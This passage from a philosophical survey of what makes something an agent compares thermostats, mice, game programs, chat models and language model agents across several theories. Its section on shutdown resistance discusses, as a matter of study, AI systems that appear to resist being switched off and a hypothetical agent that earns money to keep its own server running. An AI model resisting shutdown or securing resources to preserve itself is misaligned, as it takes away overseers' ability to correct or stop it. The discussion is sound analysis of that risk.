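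Some critics complained that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. A more interesting reply is that the woman's rule makes her behave as if she had complete preferences. Once she has given up the egg and the dollar, an observer could describe her as valuing the album at least as highly. That description works for a single run of choices, but if the trades had been offered in another order, she might have closed the gap the other way, so no one utility function would have predicted her choices in advance. Thornley seems to me to have the better argument. The question matters outside philosophy because he hopes to use preferential gaps to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down. In any case, Richens and colleagues cite evidence that current AI agents don't meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

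### Systems that home in on a target

In 2020, Alex Flint proposed a definition of optimisation that doesn't mention preferences. An *optimising system* tends to move towards a small set of target states from any point in a larger set, its *basin of attraction*, and keeps doing so even if something disturbs it on the way.

One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by minimising $(x^2-2)^2$. At each step, it computes the slope, $4x(x^2-2)$, and moves $x$ downhill by a thousandth of that amount. Starting from 1, $x$ goes to 1.004 and gradually rises to about 1.414. If someone overwrites $x$ with 3 during the run, the next step brings it to 2.916, and the program still reaches the same answer. Most software would crash or produce a wrong result after such interference. If someone overwrote $x$ with 100, which is outside the basin of attraction, the program would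 overshoot further at each step and never recover.

A ball in a bowl also qualifies as an optimising system. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside, even after a nudge, but a small barrier would stop it. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier, so the ball and robot together would withstand more kinds of disturbance. For Flint, optimisation is a matter of degree, and this robustness is one way to measure it. Billiard balls on a table don't qualify, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap doesn't qualify either, because it keeps water in the bottle but can't return any that escapes.

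A thermostat qualifies only together with its heater and the room. In winter, the system returns to about 20 degrees after someone opens and closes a window. It also has high *retargetability*, in Flint's term, because a slight turn of the dial gives it a new target. No such small change would make the ball roll somewhere else. But the system is fragile in other ways, since cutting one wire stops it.

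A metal bar that is hot at one end fits the definition, because it settles to an even temperature from almost any starting point, but few people would say that it is optimising. Whether a system counts as an optimiser also depends on how one describes it. Adding irrelevant variables that always reset to zero enlarges the basin without enlarging the target, so almost anything can look like a powerful optimiser. An algorithm that solves for the best answer in a single step never moves towards it, so it may not count. *Defining optimization*, a page on a research wiki, still lists an exact definition as yet to be found.

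Flint's definition keeps the persistence of purposeful behaviour, as when a cat finds another route around an obstacle. It doesn't require beliefs, desires or reasons, or even a distinct part of the system that does the optimising. A tree grows towards its full size and recovers from losing branches, but Flint sees no way to divide it into a part that optimises and a part being optimised.

### Agents inside their worlds

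Expected utility theory needs a division between agent and environment, because it ranks an agent's options by what each would lead to in the environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this assumption with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

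Like Alexei, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner, is separate from its environment. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives a program of length $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. But no computer could run AIXI itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI therefore doesn't consider worlds that contain another AIXI, so the proofs that it performs well don't apply there.

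Real agents are more like Demski and Garrabrant's other character, Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't hold a complete model of it. She is made of the same stuff as everything else and can alter herself. She has no fixed inputs and outputs. If an exact copy of her is running elsewhere, it will choose whatever she chooses, and whether she controls one body or two depends on where we draw the boundary around "her".

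Even easy choices become puzzling for Emmy. Suppose a program can take $5 or $10 and is designed to get as much money as possible. It has access to its own code and looks for a proof about what each choice would earn. If it proves that the $5 is better, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Consider the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If the program proved this, it would take the $5. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because logic treats any "if" statement with a false condition as true. So the program can show that the statement would be true if it were provable. By Löb's theorem, that is enough to prove the statement. Given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the $5.

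The standard account of action assumes that an agent can ask what would happen if it acted differently. The example shows that the answer is hard to define for an agent that can work out what it will do. Conditional probability doesn't provide a definition, because the probability of any result given an action that certainly won't happen is $0/0$, which is undefined.

How to find an agent's boundary isn't obvious. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, looks for one in simple simulated universes like the Game of Life. Small patterns called gliders travel across the game's grid, but when two collide, examining one moment at a time doesn't show which, if either, survived. Biehl instead looks for patterns that extend through time, in which every part makes every other part more probable. A soap bubble also fits this description, so the description identifies only possible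 agents. Biehl leaves the definition of goals to later work.

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, don't look for one correct boundary. A *Cartesian frame* is a way of dividing the world into an agent and an environment. It consists of a set $A$ of things the agent can do, a set $E$ of states the environment can be in, and a function

$$\cdot : A\times E\to W$$

that assigns a possible world in $W$ to each combination. Their example is a driver choosing a route, with numbers for how much she likes each result.

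| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Other frames can divide the same world differently. A company can be one agent, or its sales department can be an agent whose environment includes the rest of the company. The mathematics describes how such frames relate, including when one agent is a *subagent* of another. It can also represent someone who has made a commitment as a subagent of her earlier self, who had more options.

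Frames include one element of the philosophical notion of agency, the ability to do any of several things, which List also requires for free will. They don't explain why the agent does one of those things rather than another. They also don't identify which side is the agent, because swapping the rows and columns of a frame produces another frame. Swapping them in the driver's table makes the weather an agent that can choose rain, cloud or sun.

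### Reading beliefs off internal states

A stricter test is whether a machine's internal states change as beliefs should. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that we know exactly how the machine works. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent earns rewards but can't see the full state of the world. To interpret a machine as solving one, we assign each internal state a set of probabilities about the hidden part of the world. When an input moves the machine to a new state, the new probabilities must follow from the old ones by Bayes' rule. The machine's output must also be the best action given those probabilities. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a machine together with such an interpretation.

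For example, suppose a mouse is at a fork, with cheese equally likely to be on either side. It gets three sniffs, each of which points to the correct side 80% of the time. The mouse has an internal counter that goes up by one when a sniff points right and down by one when a sniff points left. By Bayes' rule, each sniff pointing right multiplies the odds that the cheese is on the right by 4, and each sniff pointing left divides them by 4. So we can interpret a count of 0 as a 50% belief that the cheese is on the right, 1 as 80% and 2 as about 94%. If the mouse goes right whenever its final count is positive, it passes.

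Now suppose that the counter goes up by two for each sniff from the right. One sniff from each side then leaves it at 1, which we can no longer interpret as 80%, because the two sniffs cancel out as evidence. But another interpretation works, in which the mouse believes that sniffs point right 4/7 of the time when the cheese is on the right and 1/7 of the time when it's on the left. A sniff from the right then multiplies the odds by 4 and one from the left halves them, which matches the counter. The mouse is wrong about how its nose works, but Biehl and Virgo require only that it reason consistently, so whether a machine passes doesn't depend on its actual environment.

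This approach keeps more of the standard theory than any other in this section. The machine has states that play the role of beliefs and determine what it does, but the goal and the hidden world exist only in the interpretation. The test also seems open to a version of Shah's objection, since every action is optimal if every action earns the same reward. The test also excludes any system whose updating is only approximately Bayesian, presumably including most animals. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) returns to an approach closer to Dennett's by interpreting only outward behaviour.

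### What competence requires

Richens and colleagues instead ask what an agent must know if it is good at many tasks. Their agent is a policy that receives a goal as part of its input. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible policy. Richens and colleagues also assume that the environment has finitely many states, the agent can observe the current state and get from any state to any other, and the environment's rules never change.

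Under these assumptions, they proved that the policy alone determines a *world model*, an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. If the true probability is $P$ and the estimate is $\hat P$, then

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P=0.75$, an agent that does at least 90% as well as possible on goals of up to 101 subgoals has a model that is off by at most 0.065. If it does only 10% as well as possible, but on goals of up to 1,001 subgoals, the error is at most 0.061. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model of its world if it does much better than chance on tasks this long.

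The proof works by offering the agent choices between bets. Suppose the mouse on the ice, which ends up on its chosen side three times out of four, can follow instructions. It must set off to the right 20 times, returning to the middle each time. Before starting, it chooses whether to squeak or stay silent. If it squeaks, it succeeds by arriving on the right at most $k$ times. If it stays silent, it succeeds by arriving there more than $k$ times. When $k$ is 14, a perfectly competent mouse stays silent, because it has a 62% chance of arriving more than 14 times. When $k$ is 15, it squeaks, because it has a 59% chance of arriving at most 15 times. Because it switches at 15 out of 20, an observer can work out the 75% from its choices alone.

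An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need to know its environment's transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues proved that nothing about these probabilities can be recovered from such an agent's policy, even if it is optimal. They also tested their recovery method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, on agents that violated the theorem's assumptions by failing some goals completely. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

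*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state of their environment. For random policies, the proof requires $\delta$ to be below one half. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original statement suggests.

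These theorems establish less than the word "contain" suggests. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for very different things, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one. Richens and colleagues say they have shown only that the information is in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. A huge lookup table like Block's would satisfy the theorem if its entries produced the right behaviour. The theorem therefore requires an agent to have the knowledge needed to act well, but doesn't require that knowledge to guide its actions. It also doesn't address desire, since the agent pursues whatever goal someone gives it.

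### How the five systems fare

All five systems maximise some utility function over histories, so this property can't distinguish them. The other definitions can, though not all of them were written for such cases.

The thermostat, its heater and the room together form an optimising system. The thermostat also passes Biehl and Virgo's test if we interpret "on" as certainty that the room is below 20 degrees and "off" as certainty that it isn't, and assume the sensor never errs. Heating a cold room is then the best action. The world-model theorem doesn't apply, because the thermostat pursues only one simple goal.

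A real mouse finds the cheese from many starting points and gets around obstacles, so it and its surroundings easily meet Flint's definition. Unlike the thermostat, the mouse probably fails Biehl and Virgo's test, because its updating is unlikely to be exactly Bayesian. If it can reach many places by multi-stage routes, something like the world-model theorem should apply to it, though an experimenter can't simply tell it which goal to pursue.

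For the game-playing program, the disturbances are the opponent's moves. A strong program reaches a win from many positions despite them, so the program and the game together are an optimising system. If the program searches ahead, it is easy to retarget, because reversing the sign of its scores for positions would make it play to lose. A frozen network that maps positions directly to moves may have no comparable setting to change. Since winning is its only goal, the theorem doesn't guarantee that it contains a model of the game.

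The chat model has little time to converge on a target. If someone inserted a wrong word halfway through its answer, it might return to the point, but the basin of attraction is small and the path back is short. It can accept many different goals, as the theorem requires, but it gives only one answer, so it never has to carry out a plan in an environment that responds.

The language model agent fits Flint's definition and the theorem best of the four artificial systems. If someone undoes one of its edits, it can detect the failing test and repair the program again, and changing one sentence of its instructions gives it a new target. It also takes its goal as an input, like the agents in the theorem. The theorem assumes a fixed and fully visible environment, which real software doesn't provide, though Cifuentes removes the need for full visibility. To the extent that the theorem carries over,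 the policy of an agent that can complete many long tasks must contain information about what its commands do. The agent could have this information and still have no goal except the one in its instructions.

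## Agency as the activity of self-maintaining systems

Most of the definitions so far leave open where an agent's goals come from. A goal can come from a prompt, as it does for the language model agent, or exist only in an observer's interpretation. Some theoretical biologists think these definitions leave out what matters most, as do cognitive scientists in the *enactive* tradition, which explains minds through the activity of living bodies in their surroundings. For them, an agent is something for which outcomes can be good or bad, because it has to keep acting to continue existing.

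Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set out an influential version of this view in *Defining Agency* (2009). They looked for what existing definitions had in common and concluded that an agent is at least a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. From this they drew three conditions, and they count anything that meets all three as an agent. Their clearest example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar.

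### Three conditions and a bacterium

The first condition, *individuality*, requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a pen and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. A bacterium makes its own boundary. Its metabolism builds the membrane that encloses it, and the membrane holds in the chemicals that the metabolism needs. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if every agent needed an observer to pick it out, that observer would need another observer, without end. Their argument shows that some observers must have boundaries that nobody else drew, but not that every agent must.

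*Interactional asymmetry* means that the agent is a source of its interaction with the environment. It is surprisingly hard to say what this involves. The agent needn't supply the energy, because a gliding bird is acting although the wind carries it. Measuring which side has more influence doesn't work either. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it are subject to the same forces nearly all the way down. Barandiaran and colleagues settled on the idea that an agent sometimes changes the conditions of the interaction:

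$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E),\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E),\qquad \Delta p=H_T(S)$$

Here $S$ is the state of the agent, $E$ is the state of the environment and $Q$ is the set of conditions that govern how each affects the other. These two equations are symmetrical, but the third is asymmetrical because, during some period $T$, the agent's own state changes $p$, the part of $Q$ within its reach. The diver's muscles change $p$ by moving the diver from solid ground into free fall. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as part of the state. Abel and colleagues have since used similar conditions to argue that agency is relative to such choices.

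The bacterium changes $p$ by altering how its flagella, the filaments that propel it, rotate. *Biological regulation* (Bich, Mossio and colleagues, 2015) describes the mechanism. While the flagella turn counter-clockwise, the bacterium swims in a fairly straight run. When a change in the chemicals outside activates its receptors, a protein called CheY picks up a phosphate group, leaves the receptors and binds to the flagella's motor. The motor reverses, and the bacterium tumbles and sets off in a new direction. It tumbles less often when the sugar concentration is increasing, so runs toward more sugar last longer. The bacterium responds only to how the concentration changes over time and has no information about where it is.

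The remaining condition, *normativity*, is that the system regulates its interactions according to a norm that it can fail to meet. A bacterium that swims the wrong way fails to meet such a norm, because it starves, whereas a planet can't fail to obey gravity. A person with Parkinson's disease is a well-defined individual and the source of their tremors, but the tremors aren't actions, because they serve no norm of that person's.

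A system must meet all three conditions at once to be an agent. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten is an individual and the warmth is good for it, but the kitten is not the agent in this case because the cat is the one acting.

### Whose norm it is

Barandiaran and colleagues derive the conditions from a more exact definition. An agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and supports at least one other, and any of them would run down on its own. The network must also change its interaction with the environment in ways that help maintain some of those processes. They call the constant threat of running down *precariousness*, and they think norms come from it. Some things have to happen for the bacterium to continue, so there is something it ought to do, whether or not anyone observes it.

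A thermostat set to 20 degrees can also fail, in a sense, if the room stays at 15. But if someone turns the dial to 15, the failure becomes a success without any change in the room, and the thermostat is no better or worse off either way. Its standard of success comes from the people who built and set it. Nobody can redefine starvation as success for the bacterium, because its standard follows from what it needs to stay intact.

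This also separates agents from the ball in a bowl and the unevenly heated metal bar, which fit Alex Flint's definition of an optimising system. Both settle into an equilibrium, but a bacterium in equilibrium with its surroundings would be dead. According to Barandiaran's *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), goals take the place of equilibria in agents.

Self-maintenance isn't enough for agency. A candle flame melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, but it can't do anything different when the wax runs low. The philosopher Alvaro Moreno, with Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo, proposed that the simplest agents are chemical systems that actively control their own boundaries, for example by pumping ions through a membrane against their natural direction of flow. In *On Minimal Autonomous Agency* (2018), Moreno distinguishes the simplest agent we know of from the simplest that could exist, whether in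 a laboratory or at the origin of life. He argues that anyone who wants to build the simplest possible agent still has to study how biology produced the simplest known one.

Bich and colleagues, who include Moreno, add that real regulation needs a dedicated subsystem that works separately from the metabolism it protects. This fits the usual model of how bacteria swim but is hard to reconcile with the 2009 definition. Barandiaran and colleagues say in a footnote that the agent as a whole must do the regulating, rather than an internal controller that follows a fixed norm. A bacterium with a fully separate steering system would swim towards an attractive chemical even if it couldn't digest it. Perhaps for this reason, their example is a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism. They leave open how to treat reflexes, which help an organism but work independently of the rest of it.

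### Language models as intelligence without agency

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, applied the three conditions to ChatGPT. They found that it does not meet the individuality condition, because people and their equipment produce and maintain it. It also isn't obvious whether the system would be the text as the network processes it, the network itself, or the hardware, which would run just as well with a different program.

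ChatGPT also fails the normativity condition, in their view, because its developers chose the error function that shaped it and a bad answer doesn't put it at risk. They think it partly meets the asymmetry condition. A chat model responds only when prompted, but its own output becomes part of its input, and memory and tools give it more influence over what happens next. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and guides his actions by leaving himself notes.

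Part of their evidence on normativity is that language models don't detect their mistakes unless prompted to check. This is a weak argument against language model agents, which can detect their mistakes from failing tests. But their main point doesn't depend on it, because a system can register an error without having anything at stake in it, as a thermostat does.

Barandiaran and Almendros don't think language models are trivial. The models learn from text that people wrote for a purpose, so their output has the structure of purposeful activity, and further training keeps it within limits that people find sensible. The philosopher Luciano Floridi had described such systems as "agency without intelligence". Barandiaran and Almendros reverse this description and call them collective intelligence without agency, or a "library-that-talks". According to Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives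 on Agency*, Barandiaran said at a symposium in May 2026 that current AI lacks the self-maintaining organisation of living agents and may be better understood as intelligence without agency.

Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, applies the same three conditions and reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that AI systems are distinct from their environments because of how people program them, that they use computing resources to affect those environments, and that they trivially have norms, such as minimising an error. On this reading, nearly any program is an agent, which Longin considers too broad. The reading also departs from the 2009 definition. Barandiaran and colleagues require the system to generate its own norms, and explicitly rule out treating a system that optimises an externally fixed function as a model of agency.

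### Goals assigned from outside

These verdicts rest on a more general argument, which several speakers at the 2026 symposium made without relying on biology. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre said that AI agents interact and adapt, but that someone else assigns their goals. Marion Korosec-Serfaty drew on Aristotle's distinction between natural things, which have a source of purpose within them, and artefacts, which get their purposes from others. Roughly, the argument is that a system needs a goal by which it can succeed or fail in order to act. If a designer supplies that goal, success is success for the designer, and the system serves someone else's goal, as a hammer does, without having one of its own.

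"External" here could mean that someone else chose the goal, or that it makes no difference to the system whether it achieves the goal. The objections affect these two versions of the argument very differently.

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher who also spoke at the symposium, warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than humans, who are themselves products of biology, upbringing and other outside influences. Nobody chooses to feel hunger, most people learn from someone else that they should keep promises, and a bacterium doesn't choose its receptors. This seems decisive against the version of the argument based on who chose the goal.

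Barandiaran and colleagues can accept Sebo's point, because they already allow that social norms begin outside the individual. They require that the individual take on a norm and then be affected by its success or failure in meeting it. Training doesn't seem to satisfy this requirement, because the training algorithm changes the network from outside in response to its failures, and after training a failure usually leaves the network as it was. A company may also withdraw a model that performs badly, but this doesn't give the model goals, just as throwing away a bad hammer doesn't give the hammer goals.

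A second reply is that training can produce goals that nobody assigned. Suppose the game-playing program learned chess from games in which capturing the queen nearly always led to a win. It might keep chasing the queen even when doing so loses the game. Its designers wanted it to win, so the new goal isn't theirs. The defenders can still say that nothing happens to the program if the queen escapes. But they would have to say the same of a system that pursued such a goal ingeniously for years, against its makers' wishes. Anyone trying to explain or predict that system's behaviour would want to say it had a goal.

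People also pursue goals that don't help them survive, as hunger strikers do. Moreno and Ruiz-Mirazo limited self-maintenance to metabolism, but Barandiaran and colleagues don't, so their account can include such cases. A network of habits can also sustain itself, and Barandiaran and Almendros describe identity as something a person maintains by acting. Their example is their own struggle to write their paper well because they identify as philosophers. A hunger striker could be maintaining an identity while harming their body. Including habits makes the account much more plausible for humans, but it also makes machines harder to exclude, since a self-sustaining pattern of behaviour doesn't obviously need living tissue.

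The third reply is that someone could build a machine that maintains itself. Barandiaran and colleagues agree that such a machine would be an agent, because they consider life sufficient for agency but not necessary. The biologists Soto and Sonnenschein think such a machine is unlikely in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (2025). They argue that an organism's functions are inseparable from its materials, whereas software can move from one computer to another, and that a machine couldn't make its own hardware. They add that every organism comes from an earlier organism. This last requirement can't be essential, because the first living cell would then not have been an agent.

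In *Wetware network-based AI*, Damiano, Fleres and colleagues propose building artificial agents from synthetic chemical networks to avoid the problem of materials. A simpler approach would be to give an ordinary robot a battery and reward it for reducing a bodily need, but the robot's parts would stay intact even if the battery went flat.

A harder case would be a language model agent that earns money by doing small jobs and uses it to rent the server it runs on. Without the server it can't work, without work it has no income, and without income the hosting company will switch it off. When its balance is low, it looks for more jobs. Each process supports another and would soon stop without such support, and the agent adjusts its dealings with the world in ways that keep them going. The wording of the 2009 definition doesn't clearly exclude this system. Its dependence on a company for hardware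 doesn't settle the matter, since a bacterium also depends on sugar that it didn't make. Soto and Sonnenschein would presumably deny that it is an agent. Barandiaran and Almendros would have more trouble doing so, because they say that genuine digital agency may still be possible.

### What resistance to shutdown would show

Audience members at the 2026 symposium asked about AI systems that appear to resist being shut down. Facal reports that some participants saw this as a possible sign of emerging agency, while others replied that behaviour alone doesn't justify attributing desires or intentions.

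On the self-maintenance account, resisting shutdown is weak evidence of agency by itself. A model might copy what threatened machines do in stories, or it might resist only as a means to finishing a task that someone gave it. Even a model that valued its own survival for its own sake wouldn't thereby meet the conditions, because the account requires a system to survive by its own activity, and a model's files stay on the disk whether it resists or not. A bacterium has no attitude to death, but it is an agent on this view because its swimming helps to keep it alive.

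A better test would be whether the system's own behaviour keeps it running. If a program repeatedly secured the computing power it needed, and would otherwise have stopped, its behaviour would help maintain it, which would be real evidence of agency on this account. Applying this test would require examining how the system and its surroundings work, not only what it did when someone tried to shut it down. The distinction does little to reduce safety concerns, because a program that blocks its own shutdown in order to finish a task is just as hard to turn off as one that does so to maintain itself.

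### The five systems

| System | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Slight: it switches the heater | No | No |
| Mouse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Game-playing program | No | Within the game | No | No |
| Chat model, one answer | No | Slight: it reacts to a prompt | No | No |
| Language model agent | No | Considerable | No | No |

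The mouse clearly counts as an agent under this definition. It rebuilds its body from what it eats and will die if it never finds food, so it looks for cheese on its own behalf. If someone puts the cheese in front of it, the mouse benefits just as much, but moving the cheese wasn't its action.

The language model agent was the strongest artificial candidate on most of the earlier accounts, but on this one it does little better than the thermostat. It chooses which files to open and recovers from its mistakes, so it initiates much of the interaction. Yet if it never finds the fault in the program, only its user is worse off. Giving it more skill or a longer task wouldn't make it a better candidate, but making it pay for its own server might.

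## Agency as a profile of several graded capacities

The accounts so far disagree about which of the five example systems are agents. Some researchers think "is it an agent?" is the wrong question. They prefer to describe how much of each of several capacities a system has, and they call this description its *profile*.

### Four lists

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, wanted to anticipate harms from AI systems before companies deployed them widely. They declined to define agency as something a system either has or lacks. Instead, they named four characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination:

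- *underspecification*, the degree to which a system can reach a goal without anyone telling it how;
- *directness of impact*, the degree to which its actions affect the world without a person in between;
- *goal-directedness*, the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective;
- *long-term planning*, the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.

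Chan and colleagues use the example of a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, read the papers and write the document, while a more agentic system would need only the topic. Factory robots can work for long periods without an operator, but Chan and colleagues say these robots lack agency because the robots affect only the product they are making.

Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes five dimensions:

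- *Goal-directedness* is minimal if the system keeps seeking or maintaining certain states in many situations, so that attributing a goal helps to predict it. It is high if the system represents separately how good various outcomes are and what its actions lead to, and chooses by combining the two. A system that merely repeats what has worked before is acting from habit.
- *Autonomy* is minimal if the system starts behaving by itself. It is high if the system also relies more on learning than on what its designers built in, and can develop goals that they didn't give it.
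- *Efficacy* is direct impact. A system has none if a person must carry out whatever it suggests, and little if it acts under supervision or only in a virtual world. It has a lot if it acts on the physical world unaided.
- *Planning* begins with the learned sensitivity to instrumental value that Butlin requires, and increases with how far ahead the system can plan.
- *Intentionality* is acting for reasons. Dung proposes that having beliefs, and being able to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or revise them, is enough for it. He leaves open whether there are less sophisticated ways to qualify.

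Goal-directedness is a precondition for the other capacities. A robot that moved at random would start its own movements and affect the world, but its behaviour would have no purpose, so Dung wouldn't call it an agent.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, list seven capacities and picture each agent as a point in a seven-dimensional space. A sponge larva can swim towards light, dodge threats and find a place to settle on a reef, but it can't plan, so its profile is low. The profile of a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and turns itself on when the floor is dusty is also low. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as we keep its limits in mind.

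Jeff Sebo's list is a series of levels, each adding to the one before. According to Facal, Sebo told the 2026 symposium that *minimal agency* consists of goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and adaptive autonomy. *Intentional agency* adds beliefs, desires and intentions. *Rational agency* adds the ability to assess one's beliefs and desires and revise them in light of reasons. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), which Sebo co-wrote, gives an earlier version with a *reflective* level between the intentional and the rational, for agents that can accept or reject their own desires but can't judge whether they are justified.

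| What the system can do | Chan and colleagues | Dung | Chai and Railton | Sebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue a goal | Goal-directedness | Goal-directedness | Goal-directedness | Minimal |
| Manage without instructions or control | Underspecification | Autonomy | Autonomy | Minimal |
| Affect the world directly | Directness of impact | Efficacy | Not listed | Minimal |
| Learn from experience | Not listed | Part of autonomy and planning | Learning | Minimal, as "adaptive" |
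| Plan ahead | Long-term planning | Planning | Planning and self-monitoring | No separate level |
| Represent the world and weigh options | Not listed | High goal-directedness; part of intentionality | Representation; expectation; decision-making | Intentional |
| Reflect on its own reasons | Not listed | Intentionality | Only in more sophisticated agents | Rational |

Chan and colleagues' list includes little about what goes on inside a system, because someone worried about harm mostly needs to know what the system will do without supervision. Sebo's levels are mostly about the system's psychology. They also come in a fixed order, whereas Dung thinks that every capacity beyond goal-directedness can vary independently. For example, someone with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, plans and acts for reasons but has very little efficacy.

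### Dung's profile of the five systems

Dung rates animals, chess engines and plain language models. The other ratings here follow from his criteria.

| System | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Acting for reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Minimal | Minimal | High | None | None |
| Mouse | Minimal, perhaps high | High | High | At least minimal | Doubtful |
| Game-playing program | Minimal; high if it searches ahead | Minimal | Low | At least minimal | Probably none |
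| Chat model, one answer | Minimal | None | None | Minimal at most | Unclear |
| Language model agent | At least minimal | Debatable | Low | Well above minimal | Unclear |

The thermostat keeps returning the room to 20 degrees, whereas a pocket calculator, Dung's example of something without goals, does nothing comparable. It switches the heater on without prompting but learns nothing, so its autonomy is minimal, and it can't plan. Its efficacy is surprisingly high, because it can act successfully on the physical world to achieve its goals without help, which is Dung's criterion.

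The mouse starts its own behaviour, learns new preferences and moves its own body, so it scores high on autonomy and efficacy. Dung expects all mammals to have at least minimal planning. Whether its goal-directedness is high depends on how it chooses the left-hand tunnel. Psychologists would test this by making the mouse ill after it eats cheese somewhere else, then putting it back at the fork. If it weighs outcomes, it should lose interest in the tunnel straight away, but if it is acting from habit, it will keep going left until that turns out badly. The mouse seems unlikely to reflect on its reasons.

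Dung counts a chess engine as goal-directed because we can predict it better by supposing, for example, that it wants to capture the queen. An engine that searches ahead also compares outcomes, so it can reach the high level. Training gave the engine the sensitivity to instrumental value that minimal planning requires. It plays without step-by-step prompting, but its policy is frozen and it can't acquire new goals. Its efficacy is low because it affects only a game. Nothing suggests that it reflects on its reasons.

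The chat model does nothing until someone sends it a prompt, and a person has to act on whatever it writes, so it scores zero on autonomy and efficacy. Dung thinks the goal of accurate text prediction is the best guide to the behaviour of language models that have had no further training. Any planning the chat model does ends with its answer. Its ability to reason in words is relevant to whether it acts for reasons but does not settle the question.

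The language model agent also waits for a user's request, but then works for hours while the surrounding software keeps prompting it. Whether this counts as starting its own behaviour depends on whether the software is part of the agent. The agent changes files directly, though only in a virtual environment and typically with a person supervising, so its efficacy is low. Its planning is much better than the chat model's, since it can put off a repair until it has found the fault. If it chooses commands by comparing their likely results, its goal-directedness is high too.

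### What profiles are good for

Profiles allow comparisons between systems that a yes-or-no definition would put together. Under Dung's rule, system $A$ has more agency than system $B$ if

$$a_i \ge b_i \ \text{for every dimension } i, \quad\text{and}\quad a_i > b_i \ \text{for at least one}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are their scores. The language model agent therefore has more agency than the chat model, provided that it acts for reasons at least as much, even if both contain the same network. But the mouse doesn't clearly have more agency than the language model agent, which may be better at planning. This seems a sensible result, and nobody has to decide how many hours of planning are worth a body.

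Profiles also make some disputes about borderline cases unnecessary. Once everyone agrees that a thermostat maintains a temperature but doesn't learn and can't plan, there may be little left to argue about except whether to call it an agent.

Different practical questions can then use different parts of the profile. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade systems on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. For them, autonomy determines how closely people need to watch a system, and efficacy determines how much damage it could do. Complex goals make it harder to check whether a system is doing what people want, and generality affects whether rules for a single industry are enough. They gave a Waymo self-driving car higher scores than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools on autonomy and efficacy but a lower score on generality, differences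 that a regulator would miss if they knew only that both were agents.

Other capacities matter for ethical questions. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* explains that intentional agency might be enough for a being to matter morally if satisfying its desires makes its life go better, but that making agreements with others requires rational agency. Dung suggests that a being's capacity to plan could affect whether killing it is wrong, because death frustrates long-term goals. Autonomy and efficacy matter more for the risk that an AI system will seek power, because people can stop helping a system that depends on them if they notice what it is doing.

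Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, thinks an uneven profile of agency helps to explain digital addiction. The paper describes a video recommender that learns to maximise viewing time. The recommender pursues this goal effectively, but has no body and acts only when a user opens the site. People recognise agents largely by their bodies and by seeing them move on their own, so users don't notice that they are dealing with something that works against their plans.

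### Choosing and weighting the capacities

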